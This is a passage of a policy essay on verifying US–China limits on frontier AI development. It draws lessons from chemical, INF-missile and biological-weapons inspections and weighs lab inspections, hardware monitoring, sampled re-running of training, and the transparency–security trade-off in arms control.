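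Congress supplemented managed access with a national-security exception in the 1998 law that lets officials seek a warrant for a chemical inspection. Section 307 allows the President to deny a request to inspect any facility in the United States if the inspection may threaten national security interests. The convention has no such exception, so a president who used this power would break the treaty while complying with American law, and other countries could cite that law to justify their own refusals. The Senate had already required, as a condition of approving the convention, that samples collected in the United States not go to foreign laboratories for analysis.

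No president has had to decide whether to use the exception against a challenge inspection. In the convention's first 28 years, to April 2025, no member requested one, even though the United States publicly accused several countries of violations. A government that requests an inspection may have to reveal what its spies know, and it will be embarrassed if the inspectors find nothing. The accused state might also demand an inspection in return. Each year without a request probably makes any future request seem more hostile.

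The convention's other inspections became routine. OPCW inspectors have made thousands of visits to declared chemical plants and to sites where states were destroying their old weapons. But inspectors have never used managed access at an undeclared secret site against the host's wishes, except in practice exercises.

### Watching the gates

The most intrusive routine inspections of modern missile plants kept the inspectors outside. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between about 500 and 5,500 kilometres. A plant in Votkinsk, a closed city near the Urals, had assembled one of the banned missiles, the Soviet SS-20, and continued to make the SS-25, a longer-range missile that the treaty allowed.

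The SS-20 and SS-25 missiles were easy to confuse because they had similar first stages and left the plant in similar canisters and railcars. The SS-20's second stage was 2.87 metres long and the SS-25's was 3.07 metres, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *INF Continuous Portal Monitoring Inspections*. American inspectors had to detect this 20-centimetre difference inside a closed canister, without entering the plant or learning more than necessary about one of the most modern Soviet missiles.

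The INF Treaty let the United States and the Soviet Union each station up to 30 inspectors outside one of the other's plants, day and night, for up to 13 years. The first 24 Americans arrived at Votkinsk, in the Soviet Union, on 2 July 1988. On the same day, 21 Soviet inspectors arrived at Magna, Utah, where a private company, Hercules, had made rocket motors for the banned Pershing II missile. The inspectors could patrol the perimeter and watch every exit.

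At Magna, a two-mile fence surrounded a working factory, and 400 to 500 vehicles passed through it each week. The Federation of American Scientists explains that the Americans had to declare any vehicle large enough to carry the first stage of a Pershing II, which was 3.68 metres long and 1.02 metres across. Soviet inspectors then checked the cargo with a tape measure and a fixed rod. This let them look for the banned missile while almost all of the company's other traffic passed uninspected.

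The hosts controlled much of the inspectors' lives. Under the treaty's inspection protocol, published by the Federation of American Scientists, the host could reject individual inspectors, and it examined their equipment to make sure it had no other use. Inspectors needed permission for leisure trips and could not go more than 50 kilometres from the site. An American nurse at Votkinsk wrote that 30 people lived on about two and a half acres. They had to ask a day ahead to go out, and the Soviets often said no.

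At Votkinsk, American inspectors could open eight randomly chosen missile canisters a year. Suppose that 80 missiles left the plant in a year and five were disguised SS-20s. Opening eight canisters would give the inspectors about a 42% chance of finding at least one SS-20. If the cheating continued at that rate for three years, the chance would rise to about 80%. That might deter a careful government, but the United States wanted to check every missile, so it brought in an X-ray machine called CargoScan.

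CargoScan caused the most serious dispute of the arrangement. The treaty allowed such a machine once both sides had agreed on the rules for using it, which they did in December 1989. American technicians declared it ready early the next year, but Soviet officials objected to details such as the storage of data on magnetic tape. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Sends Arms Pact Protest to Soviets* (1990) reported their underlying concern that the X-ray might show more of the missile than the Americans needed to measure it.

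On 1 March 1990 a railcar carrying a missile left the plant at Votkinsk, and the Soviets would not let the Americans scan it. The two sides agreed to keep it in a building in the American compound, under constant watch, while their governments discussed the problem. On the evening of 9 March plant officials announced that they were taking it away. They opened the canister to let the inspectors look inside, but also sent out two more missiles without scans. Secretary of State James Baker protested to the Soviet foreign minister, as the Federation of American Scientists recounts. Experts from both capitals then spent five days there and agreed on changes that met the Soviet objections but still let the machine make its measurement. It was scanning railcars by the end of the month.

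The dispute at Votkinsk was over an instrument that could reveal more than the treaty required. The information barrier's designers later had a similar worry about raw data. The two governments could settle the dispute quickly, partly because they had already agreed on the one thing to measure. They also had inspectors living at the site and a permanent commission in Geneva where either side could take complaints.

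Monitoring under the INF Treaty continued until 31 May 2001, the date given in the Arms Control Association's *Agreement to End INF Inspections Signed*. The Russians then left Magna. According to the Arms Control Association's *Officials Mark End of INF Treaty Inspections* (2001), the Americans stayed at Votkinsk under START, a treaty on long-range weapons, while Russia chose not to use a similar right under that treaty. The last 20 American inspectors left on 4 December 2009. Washington had wanted to extend their stay, but Moscow refused, according to AFP's *US, Russia uphold 'spirit' of expiring nuclear pact* (2009). The treaty that replaced START did not provide for resident inspectors at missile plants.

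Foreign inspectors lived outside the secret missile plant at Votkinsk for more than 20 years and did useful work there. They succeeded because a missile is too large to leave unnoticed, which is not true of a drive full of model weights. Their evidence also covered only that plant. If the Soviets had assembled SS-20s in another city, the inspectors would have seen nothing, and the United States would have had to rely on satellites, spies and inspections elsewhere.

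### The visits that increased suspicion

British and American experts had much more access at Soviet and Russian biological sites in the early 1990s, and they came away more worried. Both governments suspected that Moscow was breaking the 1972 ban on biological weapons. A Soviet scientist who defected in 1989 had told the British about a huge secret programme run partly through civilian institutes.

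In January 1991 the Soviets let a joint team visit four of those institutes. At Vector, in Siberia, a researcher mentioned work on smallpox. Only two laboratories in the world were supposed to keep that virus, and Vector was not one of them. Vector officials quickly denied what he had said. The visitors also saw equipment and buildings that seemed excessive for the peaceful research their hosts described.

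Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the programme had existed. That September the three governments agreed to visits at non-military sites, with visits to military ones to follow. Under a joint statement published by the Federation of American Scientists, experts would examine whether a site had equipment or excess capacity "inconsistent with their stated purpose". This was much harder to determine than the length of a missile stage, because a fermenter, a large vessel for growing microbes, can produce either a vaccine or a weapon. A factory may also have spare capacity because it once made weapons, because it is preparing to make them, or because its managers expected more customers.

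The British government gave two different accounts of the visits to Russia. In April 1994 a minister listed five sites and dated the visits to November 1992, September 1993 and January 1994, according to Hansard (1994), the record of Parliament. In a later answer in Hansard, the government mentioned four sites and visits in October 1993 and January 1994. That answer may have left out the November 1992 visit.

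At some sites the experts again found more production capacity than the declared work seemed to need, and the explanations did not convince them. They had no agreed measurement, equivalent to a green light or a tape measure, that could settle the matter, so they had to judge whether their hosts were telling the truth. Many of those hosts came from institutions that had recently lied to them, and a truthful but incomplete answer would have been hard to tell from another lie.

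The Russians visited American and British sites in return, and this did not build trust either. Kanatjan Alibekov, a senior official of the Soviet programme, had toured American facilities in December 1991 and found no sign of a weapons programme. He later said that colleagues in Moscow still wanted to claim in the official report that there was one. When Russian experts visited pharmaceutical plants in 1994, they too treated old or unused equipment as suspicious, and the companies worried about their trade secrets.

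The three governments never agreed on rules for visiting military laboratories, so the sites that worried the West most stayed closed. The visits to civilian institutes stopped before they became routine. Another minister told Parliament that the 1992 agreement allowed the governments to exchange information only in confidence (Hansard). Outsiders therefore could not examine the findings to judge whether the suspicions were fair.

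## How could a secured AI laboratory be inspected?

If an inspector copies the weights of a frontier model, her government has the model, and the host may not notice because its own copy is still there. By contrast, a government whose inspector learns how a warhead works would still need plutonium and a factory to build one.

The work of a frontier laboratory is also hard to see from outside. Harack and colleagues explain that satellite pictures show roughly how large a data centre is, and other sources may indicate what hardware it contains, but neither reveals what the chips are computing. The same data centre can train a medical model one month and a tool for cyberattacks the next. AMC Insights (2026) compares this with sarin, a nerve agent with no civilian use. A chemical inspector can check whether sarin is present, but an AI inspector may have to judge whether a capability is dangerous.

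The length of a missile stage at Votkinsk stayed the same for years, so inspectors could keep using the same measurement. Engineers at a frontier laboratory start new computing jobs every day, and AMC Insights estimates that AI capabilities change on a cycle of 6 to 24 months. A rule against a particular training method could be out of date before inspectors learn to recognise the method.

The inspector's own tools may also be a route for theft. Her test software has to run on machines that hold the secrets, so the host will fear that the software copies them. Even her test questions can be used to spy. Harack and colleagues imagine an inspector secretly testing whether a model recognises a certain camouflage pattern, which would tell her government about a weakness in the host's armed forces. The host therefore wants to read her questions in advance, but this would also let it prepare the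 model for them.

In other ways a data centre is easier to inspect than a warhead store. A glimpse of a weapon can reveal its design, but walking past a rack of chips reveals almost nothing about the models running on it. Inspectors can also count the chips, and a computer used for the inspection can delete the data it has processed.

### Inspectors who read almost everything

The most intrusive proposal is whole-lab inspection, set out in AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (5 August 2026). American and Chinese inspectors would work inside each other's frontier laboratories with broad physical access. They could also read, but not change, each laboratory's internal messages, work logs, code and records of chip use. The article compares their access to a chief security officer's, but without the power to operate anything.

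Inspecting a secured AI laboratory needs no new technology. Most AI companies already record their employees' screens and keystrokes, according to AI Frontiers, and save the logs of their experiments. Inspectors could use AI agents to search these records for possible violations, then question the staff and examine the machines.

This access would let inspectors check rules that they could not check by counting chips. To enforce a ban on AI systems doing AI research on their own, inspectors could rank jobs by how much computation they use and examine the largest. They could also limit how long AI agents work unsupervised and stop the agents from launching training runs. To enforce limits on post-training, the later stage of training that sharpens particular skills, they could measure how much a model improved and see which skills the training data targeted. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions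 on Frontier AI Research*, surveys mechanisms for this kind of rule and warns that some are not ready to use and others might prove undesirable.

One objection to inspection is that the inspectors would learn the company's secrets, but AI Frontiers argues that a rival state can steal them anyway. Researchers change jobs, publish papers and discuss breakthroughs on the company's messaging system. Even if a laboratory closed these gaps, foreign spies could bribe or threaten its staff, break into its network or tamper with its hardware before delivery. If a country raced ahead, its methods would soon leak to its rival, so it would give up little by letting the rival's inspectors in.

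This argument depends on what the rival's spies would have learned without the inspection. The extra loss could be small at a laboratory they have already penetrated, and Harris and Harris believe they have penetrated every American one. But spies who could steal a laboratory's secrets may not have done so, and they usually get only fragments, late and at some risk. An inspector would have complete, current and searchable records.

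The argument would be much weaker for a laboratory that reached SL5, because SL5 is meant to withstand the thefts that AI Frontiers considers inevitable. The company would have spent heavily to keep out one of the two states most capable of robbing it, and would then be admitting that state's inspectors. If the protection had worked, almost everything the inspectors read would be new to their government.

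Part of the argument would still hold. SL5 is better at protecting weights than ideas, so some methods would probably leak even from a very secure laboratory. AI Frontiers does not include weights in its list of records to open, and the host would give up less under a version that expressly excluded them. SL5 would still protect the laboratory from criminals and from states outside the agreement. If both sides kept to a slowdown, neither could immediately use the other's methods to train a stronger model, though the methods would become valuable again if the agreement ended.

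Inspections could weaken security against third parties. A single account that can read all the company's messages, code and logs would be an excellent target for other intelligence services. The host would have to protect that account as carefully as the model weights, and trust the inspectors to protect their notes just as carefully.

A permanent team of foreign inspectors would also be very hard to accommodate under the SL5 draft. The escort rule suits a visit of a few days, but twenty inspectors working there all year would need constant supervision by the small group trusted with the weights. The alternative is to screen the inspectors and give them a trusted status of their own, but a foreign official could not pass a screening designed to exclude people who work for foreign governments. The host would need a separate category for treaty inspectors, with access to the records but never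 to the weight enclaves.

Recruitment could be another weak point. AMC Insights puts salaries at $80,000 to $130,000 for international nuclear and chemical inspectors, and $500,000 to $3 million for senior engineers at frontier AI companies. An inspector able to understand the training code would have tempting job offers from the companies she inspected or their competitors. The chemical weapons inspectorate already loses expertise because its staff may serve only seven years. In AI, each departing inspector would also take knowledge of a laboratory's methods that rivals could hire her for.

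AI Frontiers points to the Cold War, when American and Russian inspectors counted warheads at each other's bases. They could count the warheads without learning how to build one. A frontier laboratory's work logs contain the methods themselves, so reading them is closer to studying a warhead's blueprints.

Even perfect access to known laboratories would not reveal a hidden one. To find hidden laboratories, AI Frontiers proposes requiring the leading chip producers to hand over their production and sales records, then comparing the total with the number of chips at declared sites. Satellite images and electricity use would provide further checks. The plan is sensible, but it requires inspecting chip factories in both countries as well as AI companies. The case for inspecting whole laboratories is strongest while they are still easy to steal from, and for research rules that instruments cannot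 check.

### Evaluators with an employee's access

Two companies already support a milder arrangement. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), called for AI companies to slow the improvement of their models so that safety work could keep up. With the essay, Anthropic committed to giving outside evaluators permanent access, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*.

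The evaluators would be an outside team with continuing access similar to a company employee's. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* lists their tasks: checking that the company follows its safety practices, reporting incidents, and helping assess whether models behave as their developers intend. They would examine the training process as well as finished models. OpenAI head Sam Altman said his company would do the same, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*.

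An embedded evaluator could see almost as much as a whole-lab inspector, but would check the company against its own promises and would not report to a rival state. Amodei's pledge is not an offer to admit Chinese inspectors, since he treats coordination with authoritarian governments as a separate and considerably harder step. He also wants tighter limits on China's access to chips and stronger protection against the theft of models.

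Export law partly determines whether a foreigner could hold such a post. When the Commerce Department restricted two Anthropic models in June, the company cut off everyone's access to them, including that of its own foreign employees. Just Security reports that the department lifted the controls on 30 June after two weeks of negotiation, but only for those two models. Administration officials had earlier discussed barring foreign employees of American laboratories from frontier models. A British evaluator could lose her access within days of starting work, even if the company wanted her to stay. Permanent residents of the United States would be less likely to lose access under the ordinary export rules.

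A laboratory that followed the SL5 draft could in principle appoint a foreign evaluator if it could vet her to the same standard as its staff. It could not vet a serving Chinese official to that standard. At a laboratory with classified records, giving a foreign evaluator the same access as an employee would normally also require a clearance that she could not get.

A foreign government might instead rely on an evaluator it did not employ. METR, an American non-profit organisation that tests AI models, has reviewed Anthropic's reports on the risk that its models might commit sabotage. In February 2026, METR published how it protects the confidential information it receives. Such an organisation could report to both governments on whether a laboratory was complying with an agreement, but the Chinese government would have little reason to believe an American body that depended on American companies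 for its access. A team drawn from several countries, with each government allowed to reject individual members, would be more convincing, although its members would still remember the confidential information they read.

### Instruments in place of readers

Machines can check secret information against a rule and report only the result, much like the information barriers that scientists built for warhead inspections. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) explains that governments need some such check because a state may see a strategic advantage in breaking an agreement. Some verification methods are much closer to being ready for use than others.

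| Method | What the inspector learns | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Chip counts | The most computation a site could have done | Usable now at declared sites |
| Network taps | Whether traffic between chips fits the declared work | Needs new devices and analysis methods |
| Power sensors | Roughly how hard the chips were working | Simple meters exist; detailed inference from them is unsolved |
| Sampled re-running | Whether the declared training really produced the model | Needs trusted computers and better checks against faked records |
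| Confidential computing | The answer to an agreed question about secret data | On some recent chips, but doubtful against a state that owns them |
| Neutral data centre | The same, on machines that neither side controls alone | Nobody has published a robust security design |

Thousands of chips training one model have to exchange data constantly, so the traffic contains evidence of what they are doing. A network tap records this traffic, and a secure computer compares the recording with the work the laboratory declared. Baker and colleagues think engineers could add taps to existing machines, though the strongest versions would need redesigned hardware around the chips. Analysts also need a reliable way to tell from the traffic whether a group of chips did only the declared work. At an SL5 site the traffic is encrypted, so the tap would need the keys.

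Power sensors measure only electricity, so they do not involve the keys. The inspector adds up the computation that the declared jobs should have required and compares the total with an estimate based on the power the chips drew. This estimate is difficult to make because two jobs can use the same electricity but do different amounts of computation, depending on how efficiently the software uses the chips. Baker and colleagues list modelling the relationship between power and computation as an unsolved problem.

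Sampled re-running tests whether the laboratory trained the model as it declared. During training, the laboratory saves copies of the model's state, called checkpoints, at regular intervals. The inspector picks some of these intervals at random. For each one, a trusted computer starts from the first checkpoint, reruns the training with the declared code and data, and compares the result with the next checkpoint. If the laboratory has lied about that part of the run, the two should not match.

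A small random sample is likely to catch a large lie. Suppose the laboratory has falsified 5% of the run's 10,000 intervals. One random check misses the deception 95% of the time, but the probability that 60 checks all miss it is about 0.95⁶⁰, or 5%. The inspector therefore has about a 95% chance of finding a false interval after repeating only 0.6% of the training.

The real chance would be lower if the laboratory could construct false records that pass the test. Baker and colleagues list detecting such records among the main open problems. Computers that share a calculation can also produce slightly different results each time, so the test must allow a small mismatch, and a larger allowance would make cheating easier. Even a perfect test would confirm only the run that the laboratory declared and would not rule out an undeclared one.

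Confidential computing could keep the data hidden during such tests, even from the machine's owner. Lawfare points out that both sides can check the code byte by byte to see that it keeps and sends nothing it should not, which is impossible with a human inspector. Lawfare also describes a demonstration in which OpenMined, a non-profit, worked with Anthropic and Britain's AI Security Institute to show how both sides could inspect the code before using it. The demonstration involved a willing company and an allied government, so it is weak evidence that the method would work with a hostile state.

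A hostile state would own the building and could work on the chips in private. Harack and colleagues write that a competent state with unrestricted physical access to hardware can undermine any control built into it. Inspectors would therefore have to watch the machines with cameras or seal them in tamper-proof enclosures, and be present when engineers replaced broken parts. SL5 staff would accept the enclosures more readily than the cameras.

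Using several methods together can make cheating much harder. Harack and colleagues calculate that a cheat with a 20% chance of getting past one check and a 5% chance of getting past another has only a 1% chance of getting past both. This is correct only if the checks are independent, which they would not be if the host could defeat both with false records.

The two groups disagree somewhat about how soon the equipment could be ready. Harack and colleagues think engineers might design and install some devices outside the chips after only several months of concentrated work, but that new features inside the chips would take years. They think rules on data-centre computation can't be verified today but could be after about five years of serious effort. Baker and colleagues also expect that several layers of checks could eventually work, but say that many of these technologies have not yet been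 built or stress-tested.

Both assessments date from 2025. In 2026 the newsletter amodo reported, in *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, that researchers were developing pilots of verification systems. They hope to prove, among other things, that a group of chips is running finished models and not training new ones. Scher's warning about methods that are not ready also comes from 2026, so the gap had not closed by the middle of that year.

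### A data centre on neutral ground

Two rival states could each refuse to let the other's computer examine their secrets, so Harack and colleagues propose that they build a third computer together, in a country not closely aligned with either. Both states would inspect every component, guard the building jointly and approve whatever entered or left.

The laboratory would first make a cryptographic commitment during its ordinary work, which is a short code calculated from a much larger set of data, such as a checkpoint. The code reveals nothing useful about the data, but if anyone changes the data later, the code no longer matches. The laboratory would give the inspector the code immediately and keep the data.

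Later the laboratory sends the encrypted data to the neutral centre, where a program confirms that they match the code. Another program, which both sides have read, then tests whether the data comply with the agreement. Both governments receive the answer, and the centre deletes the data. If either side feared an attack on the building, it could have the right to wipe or destroy every memory device inside.

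Human judgment might still be necessary when a program gives an ambiguous result. Harack and colleagues suggest letting a person examine selected material inside the centre and send out only a yes or no to each question. Because she would remember what she saw, she might have to accept a ban on working for any state or leading AI company for several years. In extreme cases, she might have to live somewhere isolated. The researchers doubt this would be workable unless an important agreement was about to fail.

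The centre itself would be an exceptionally valuable target because it would hold the most sensitive data of two great powers. Harack and colleagues acknowledge that some of its security problems have no publicly known robust solutions. Isolating the centre from outside networks would help protect it against hackers but make it harder for the two governments to monitor the building remotely.

The rules for an SL5 laboratory keep its weights, its best-protected secret, inside an enclave. Sending them to a building shared with its most dangerous rival would break those rules. The laboratory would probably agree more readily to a small checking computer inside its own enclave, built and sealed by both sides. The weights would then stay in the enclave, but the laboratory's engineers would have months to attack the computer.

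The states could also do some of their training at the neutral centre, so that the data would not have to leave the building to be checked. Governments would then have a reason to stay in the agreement, because one that left would risk losing its chips. Few governments would put their best chips abroad on those terms at the start, but Harack and colleagues suggest that governments could move the chips in small, equal steps.

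### Checking a cap on an air-gapped site

Suppose the United States and China cap the computation for any one model at 10²⁶ operations. An inspector has to check the past 90 days of computation at an American site with an air-gapped network and 50,000 chips. If each chip performs 400 trillion operations a second, it does about 3.5 × 10¹⁹ in a day, so the cap equals about 2.9 million chip-days.

| Use of the site over 90 days | Million chip-days |
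|---|---|
| Declared training run | 2.4 |
| Declared experiments and internal use of models | 1.5 |
| Declared idle time | 0.6 |
| Total capacity | 4.5 |

The declared run is under the cap by about 0.5 million chip-days. To break the cap at this site, the company would have to have secretly used more than that on the same model, taking it from the experiments or the idle time. The inspector therefore needs only to be confident that the false entries add up to less than 0.5 million chip-days, and does not have to account for every hour of every chip.

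The inspector starts by counting the chips. She needs to enter the halls, open a random selection of racks and compare serial numbers with the manufacturer's sales records. The SL5 draft allows an escorted visitor into the rooms but forbids her camera and wireless scanner. Opening a rack would also remove its shielding while it processed a protected model. Instead of her own equipment, she could use paper lists or a wired scanner supplied by the host. To reduce the risk that the scanner is rigged, the host could provide several and let her choose. Staff could open the racks during scheduled maintenance, provided that she chose which ones shortly beforehand.

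She needs a record of the site's electricity use to check the idle time. A sensor beside the chips would break the controls on foreign devices and might reveal details of the research. A meter on the main supply, outside the secured rooms, would be much easier to accept. Suppose a working chip and its share of the cooling use 1.3 kilowatts. If all the supposedly idle chips had been working, the site would have used up to 15% more electricity than declared. The difference would be somewhat smaller because idle chips use power too, but a good meter could probably detect it. Both sides would need to install and seal the meter before the 90 days began.

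Checking the training run is much more intrusive. The inspector needs the code, the data and a series of checkpoints, which together contain almost everything the laboratory wants to protect. Reading them herself would breach the weight enclave and expose the algorithmic secrets. Instead, a jointly built computer inside the enclave can re-run a sample of the training intervals and report only whether they match. If the run is divided into 10,000 intervals, each represents 240 chip-days. Re-running 60 of them would take 14,400 chip-days, or about a month on a computer with 500 chips of the same speed.

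This computer could also correct an error that the chip count might hide. If better software had let the chips perform 500 trillion operations a second, the same 2.4 million chip-days would have produced about 1.04 × 10²⁶ operations and broken the cap. For a standard model, engineers can also calculate the total by multiplying the number of parameters (the learned numbers) by the number of tokens (the fragments of text it trained on), and then by six. A model with a trillion parameters and 13.8 trillion tokens needs about 8.3 × 10²⁵ operations, which matches the total for the declared 2.4 million chip-days at the slower speed. The laboratory will probably want to keep the parameter and token counts secret, so the computer should do the calculation and show the inspector only whether the total is below the cap.

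The experiments contain the laboratory's newest ideas, but the inspector needs to know that they were not secretly part of the large run. If she read the job logs, she would break the need-to-know rule and learn where the research was heading. Instead, a program that both sides have examined could sort the jobs, add up their computation and select some to re-run. If a violation were hidden entirely in the experiments, at least a third of their computation would have to come from false jobs. Ten random selections, weighted by job size, would include at least one false job about 98% of the time. But the program must also recognise a false job when it re-runs one, which Baker and colleagues consider an unsolved problem.

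The inspector then has to take her findings out of the laboratory. Detailed logs would break the rules on data leaving the site and could become sensitive when combined. She needs only a signed form with an agreed answer to each question, which staff can read in full before she leaves. She can carry the form out on paper, so the air gap and the bandwidth limit don't prevent this.

The inspector's result would still cover only one site and one period. The company could have trained the model elsewhere first, or could continue training it elsewhere. The air gap helps a little, because a model is a very large file and SL5 staff must hold incoming data in a staging area. If the laboratory commits to its import records as it makes them, the checking computer can look for a model that arrived partly trained. Finding a secret site would require the chip tracking that AI Frontiers proposes, or information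 from spies.

With the methods available now, the inspector could count the chips and measure the electricity, but could not confirm the training run without seeing secrets. Two governments that wanted an agreement soon could write a rule that is easier to check. A site with fewer than about 32,000 of these chips could not reach the cap within 90 days at the assumed speed. If the agreement limited each site to that number and made the laboratories declare when a model moved or a run continued, the inspector could check much more of the agreement by counting chips. The limit would also restrict honest companies that wanted larger sites for other purposes. The inspector would still have the harder task of making sure that several sites were not training one model together, which Harack and colleagues assume will become practical.

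### Keeping AI away from weapons

Harack and colleagues advise governments not to put AI data centres beside advanced weapons or the factories that make them. An inspector would learn little that matters from walking through a hall of chips, but may learn something valuable from passing a new missile on the way. If the two were side by side, the host would refuse the visit or have to move the chips or the weapons in a hurry before agreeing to it.

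Governments can follow this advice before they have negotiated anything, and it costs least while they are still choosing sites. It conflicts with building secure AI centres on the grounds of existing weapons laboratories, which already have guards and fences. A separate site would need its own guards, but the host would not have to hide a warhead programme from every AI inspector. If a shared site is unavoidable, a separate entrance and a fixed route would at least reduce what inspectors see.

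The advice does not work for chips that the armed forces use, because the armed forces will want to keep the chips' locations secret. Harack and colleagues suggest putting some of these chips in data centres the size of a shipping container, which inspectors could check without knowing where the data centres were.

Both sides would examine the open container at a shared facility, then install tamper sensors and seal it. The host could then take it anywhere. The container would keep sending data to the inspectors through the host's network, which would hide its location. If it stopped sending for longer than an agreed time, the host would have to bring it back for another inspection.

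Sensors that register vibration or electrical disturbance might help inspectors locate the container if they picked up an event whose time and place the inspectors knew. Shielding and less precise sensors would reduce this danger but make tampering harder to detect. Broken chips would be another problem, since every repair would mean opening the container or returning it to the shared facility. Constant communication would also be incompatible with an air-gapped network, unless the host made an exception for a channel that could carry only the monitoring signal.

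The containers would suit running finished models better than training new ones. Under one version of the proposal, all major training would stay in large data centres at known locations, while the military could run its models from hidden containers. A state that left the agreement would expose its training centres to attack, but its armed forces would keep some of their computing power. Neither side could disarm the other with a surprise strike on the known sites, so each would have less reason to attempt one. Harack and colleagues call the idea highly speculative, and armed forces may refuse even this much monitoring of the computers they would use in a war.

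## Does classification make an agreement harder to reach?

An arms control agreement would usually leave both sides better off than an arms race, yet states sign few of them. The common explanation is that each side fears secret cheating. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, point out that a state could remove this fear by letting its rival inspect it. They argue that states often refuse because of a transparency–security trade-off. Their model of this trade-off also helps to work out how classifying AI laboratories would affect the chances of an agreement.

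### Enough access, but not too much

In the model, a host can secretly build new weapons, and a rival that fears this can attack or build weapons of its own. Both states would do better if the host promised not to arm and received better terms in their dispute in return. Such a deal holds only if monitoring is good enough to deter cheating, which Coe and Vaynman call the transparency requirement. Leaving out the discount that the model applies to future gains, the condition is:

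[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λG − k

λ is the chance that a secret programme succeeds in a given period, and τ is the chance that the rival detects a programme that has not yet succeeded. S is the value the deal creates by avoiding an arms race or war. G is how much better off the host would be after success than after punishment, and k is the cost of trying. The expression in square brackets is the total chance that the rival learns of the cheating. It includes λ because a state with new weapons usually wants its rival to know about them. If λ is 0.05 and τ is 0.6, the total is 0.62.

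The security requirement sets an upper limit on access. An inspecting state learns about more than compliance, and with enough access it would gain more by using that knowledge in an attack or an arms race than by keeping the agreement. The host will not allow that much access. If the inspecting state needs more access than this limit allows to verify compliance, the two states cannot make a deal. Coe and Vaynman show in an appendix that their main results also hold when both sides can arm.

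One result of the model is especially relevant to AI. If the host lost nothing by opening up, it could allow enough access to make detection certain, so a deal would always be possible, however much the host could gain by cheating. Even for a decisive weapon, then, the obstacle to a deal is the other secrets that inspectors would see while looking for it.

### An example with invented numbers

This example uses invented numbers and is simpler than the model because it treats the danger from exposed secrets as a loss to the host. The agreement is worth 8 to the host before that loss.

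| Access | Chance of detecting cheating | Cost to the host | What the host has left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declarations and satellite pictures | 0.1 | 0 | 8 |
| Chip counts and an outside power meter | 0.4 | 2 | 6 |
| Job logs and sampled re-running of training | 0.7 | 6 | 2 |
| Inspectors who read nearly all records | 0.9 | 15 | −7 |

Suppose the host would gain 12 by cheating undetected and lose the agreement's value of 8 if the inspector caught it. The inspector then needs a detection chance of at least 0.6, where the expected gain from cheating (0.4 × 12) and the expected loss (0.6 × 8) are both 4.8. At that threshold, only access to job logs and sampled re-running works for both sides. Chip counts give too low a chance of detection, and the host would lose more by letting the inspector read nearly all the records than it gains from the agreement.

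Now suppose the host classifies its training records, and showing them becomes more harmful because they are kept alongside military work. The harm from this access rises from 6 to 9, which gives the host a net loss of 1, so no level of access works even though the host is as honest and the inspector as skilled as before. If an information barrier then reduces the harm to 3, the host has a net gain of 5 and a deal is possible again.

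Higher stakes can also prevent a deal even when nothing is classified. If undetected cheating would be worth 32 to the host, the inspector needs a 0.8 chance of detecting it. Only the most intrusive access provides that chance, and the host will refuse such access.

### The historical evidence and its critics

Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships but not aircraft or armies. Battleships took years to build, and spies could watch the work. Factories that made civilian aircraft could quickly switch to bombers, so limits on air forces would have needed intrusive inspections, as limits on AI data centres would now. Britain refused such inspections largely because its stocks of war material were dangerously low. If inspectors had revealed this, France would have doubted Britain's promise to defend it against Germany. A government may likewise refuse an AI inspection to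 hide how far behind it is.

In the early 1980s, during negotiations over the INF missile treaty, the United States proposed inspections "anytime, anywhere", then realised it could not accept Soviet inspectors at its own sites on those terms. The second round of talks succeeded after the Americans narrowed their proposal to the kind of monitoring that inspectors later did at Votkinsk.

The three settings Coe and Vaynman examined, including Iraq after the Gulf War, cannot show how often the trade-off is decisive. Arms races in these settings account for almost 40% of all arming in the past two centuries, but that figure measures only the size of the races, and other causes may have kept them going.

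One such cause is that governments may not want a deal. Weisiger (2024), in *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations*, argues that states have to be open to an agreement before inspection matters, and that today's nuclear powers do not seem to be. Cold War leaders did not take the danger seriously until the Cuban Missile Crisis forced them to. In the example, a government that valued the agreement at 1 instead of 8 would refuse even a chip count, whether or not its laboratories were classified.

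States also use arms control for other ends. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (Maurer, 2018) describes policymakers pursuing disarmament, stability and advantage over a rival at the same time. Cameron (2020), in *What History Can Teach*, argues that the superpowers used arms control to contain challenges to their joint dominance. Coe and Vaynman reply to work of this kind that even a state seeking superiority should prefer to gain it through an agreement, using as few resources as possible. Their argument is less convincing if one side expects an AI race to leave it permanently dominant, because its rival would never concede that much in an agreement.

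The trade-off also does not explain why states that refused inspections for years suddenly accept them. Vaynman's later book, *Enemies in Agreement* (2026), attributes much of this to political upheaval inside the rival state. A government that is 90% sure its rival will cheat has little reason to negotiate. If a change in the rival's leadership lowers that estimate to nearer 50%, the government may risk a deal, but only with intrusive monitoring. The Reagan administration was in this position in 1987, when its officials disagreed about whether the new Soviet leaders intended to cooperate. Vaynman counts about 225 arms control agreements since 1713, only slightly more than the number of wars between states.

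### How classification could prevent a deal

Coe and Vaynman compare two kinds of host country. In the first, civilian firms own the sites that inspectors need to see, and a free press already reports much of what the inspectors would learn. In the second, the armed forces own the sites and the government conceals most of its affairs, so inspections endanger this kind of host much more. Moving an American laboratory from commercial ownership to a classified government site would make the United States more like the second kind, even if the laboratory's engineers continued the same research.

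Classification would also give more officials the power to say no to inspections. Soviet officers long opposed foreign inspections. According to memoirs and Politburo records that Coe and Vaynman cite, the political leaders eventually concluded that the officers were mainly hiding waste and incompetence, and overruled them. A president can overrule American security officials too, but would be blamed if an inspector then learned something important, so it is safer for the president to agree with them.

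These officials can also demand better monitoring of the other side. In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) recalls the talks on a complete nuclear test ban in early 1963, when the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year and the United States wanted seven. Both numbers were political judgments about how much doubt a government could accept, not scientific findings. The treaty the two governments signed later that year did not cover underground tests, the ones that needed inspections.

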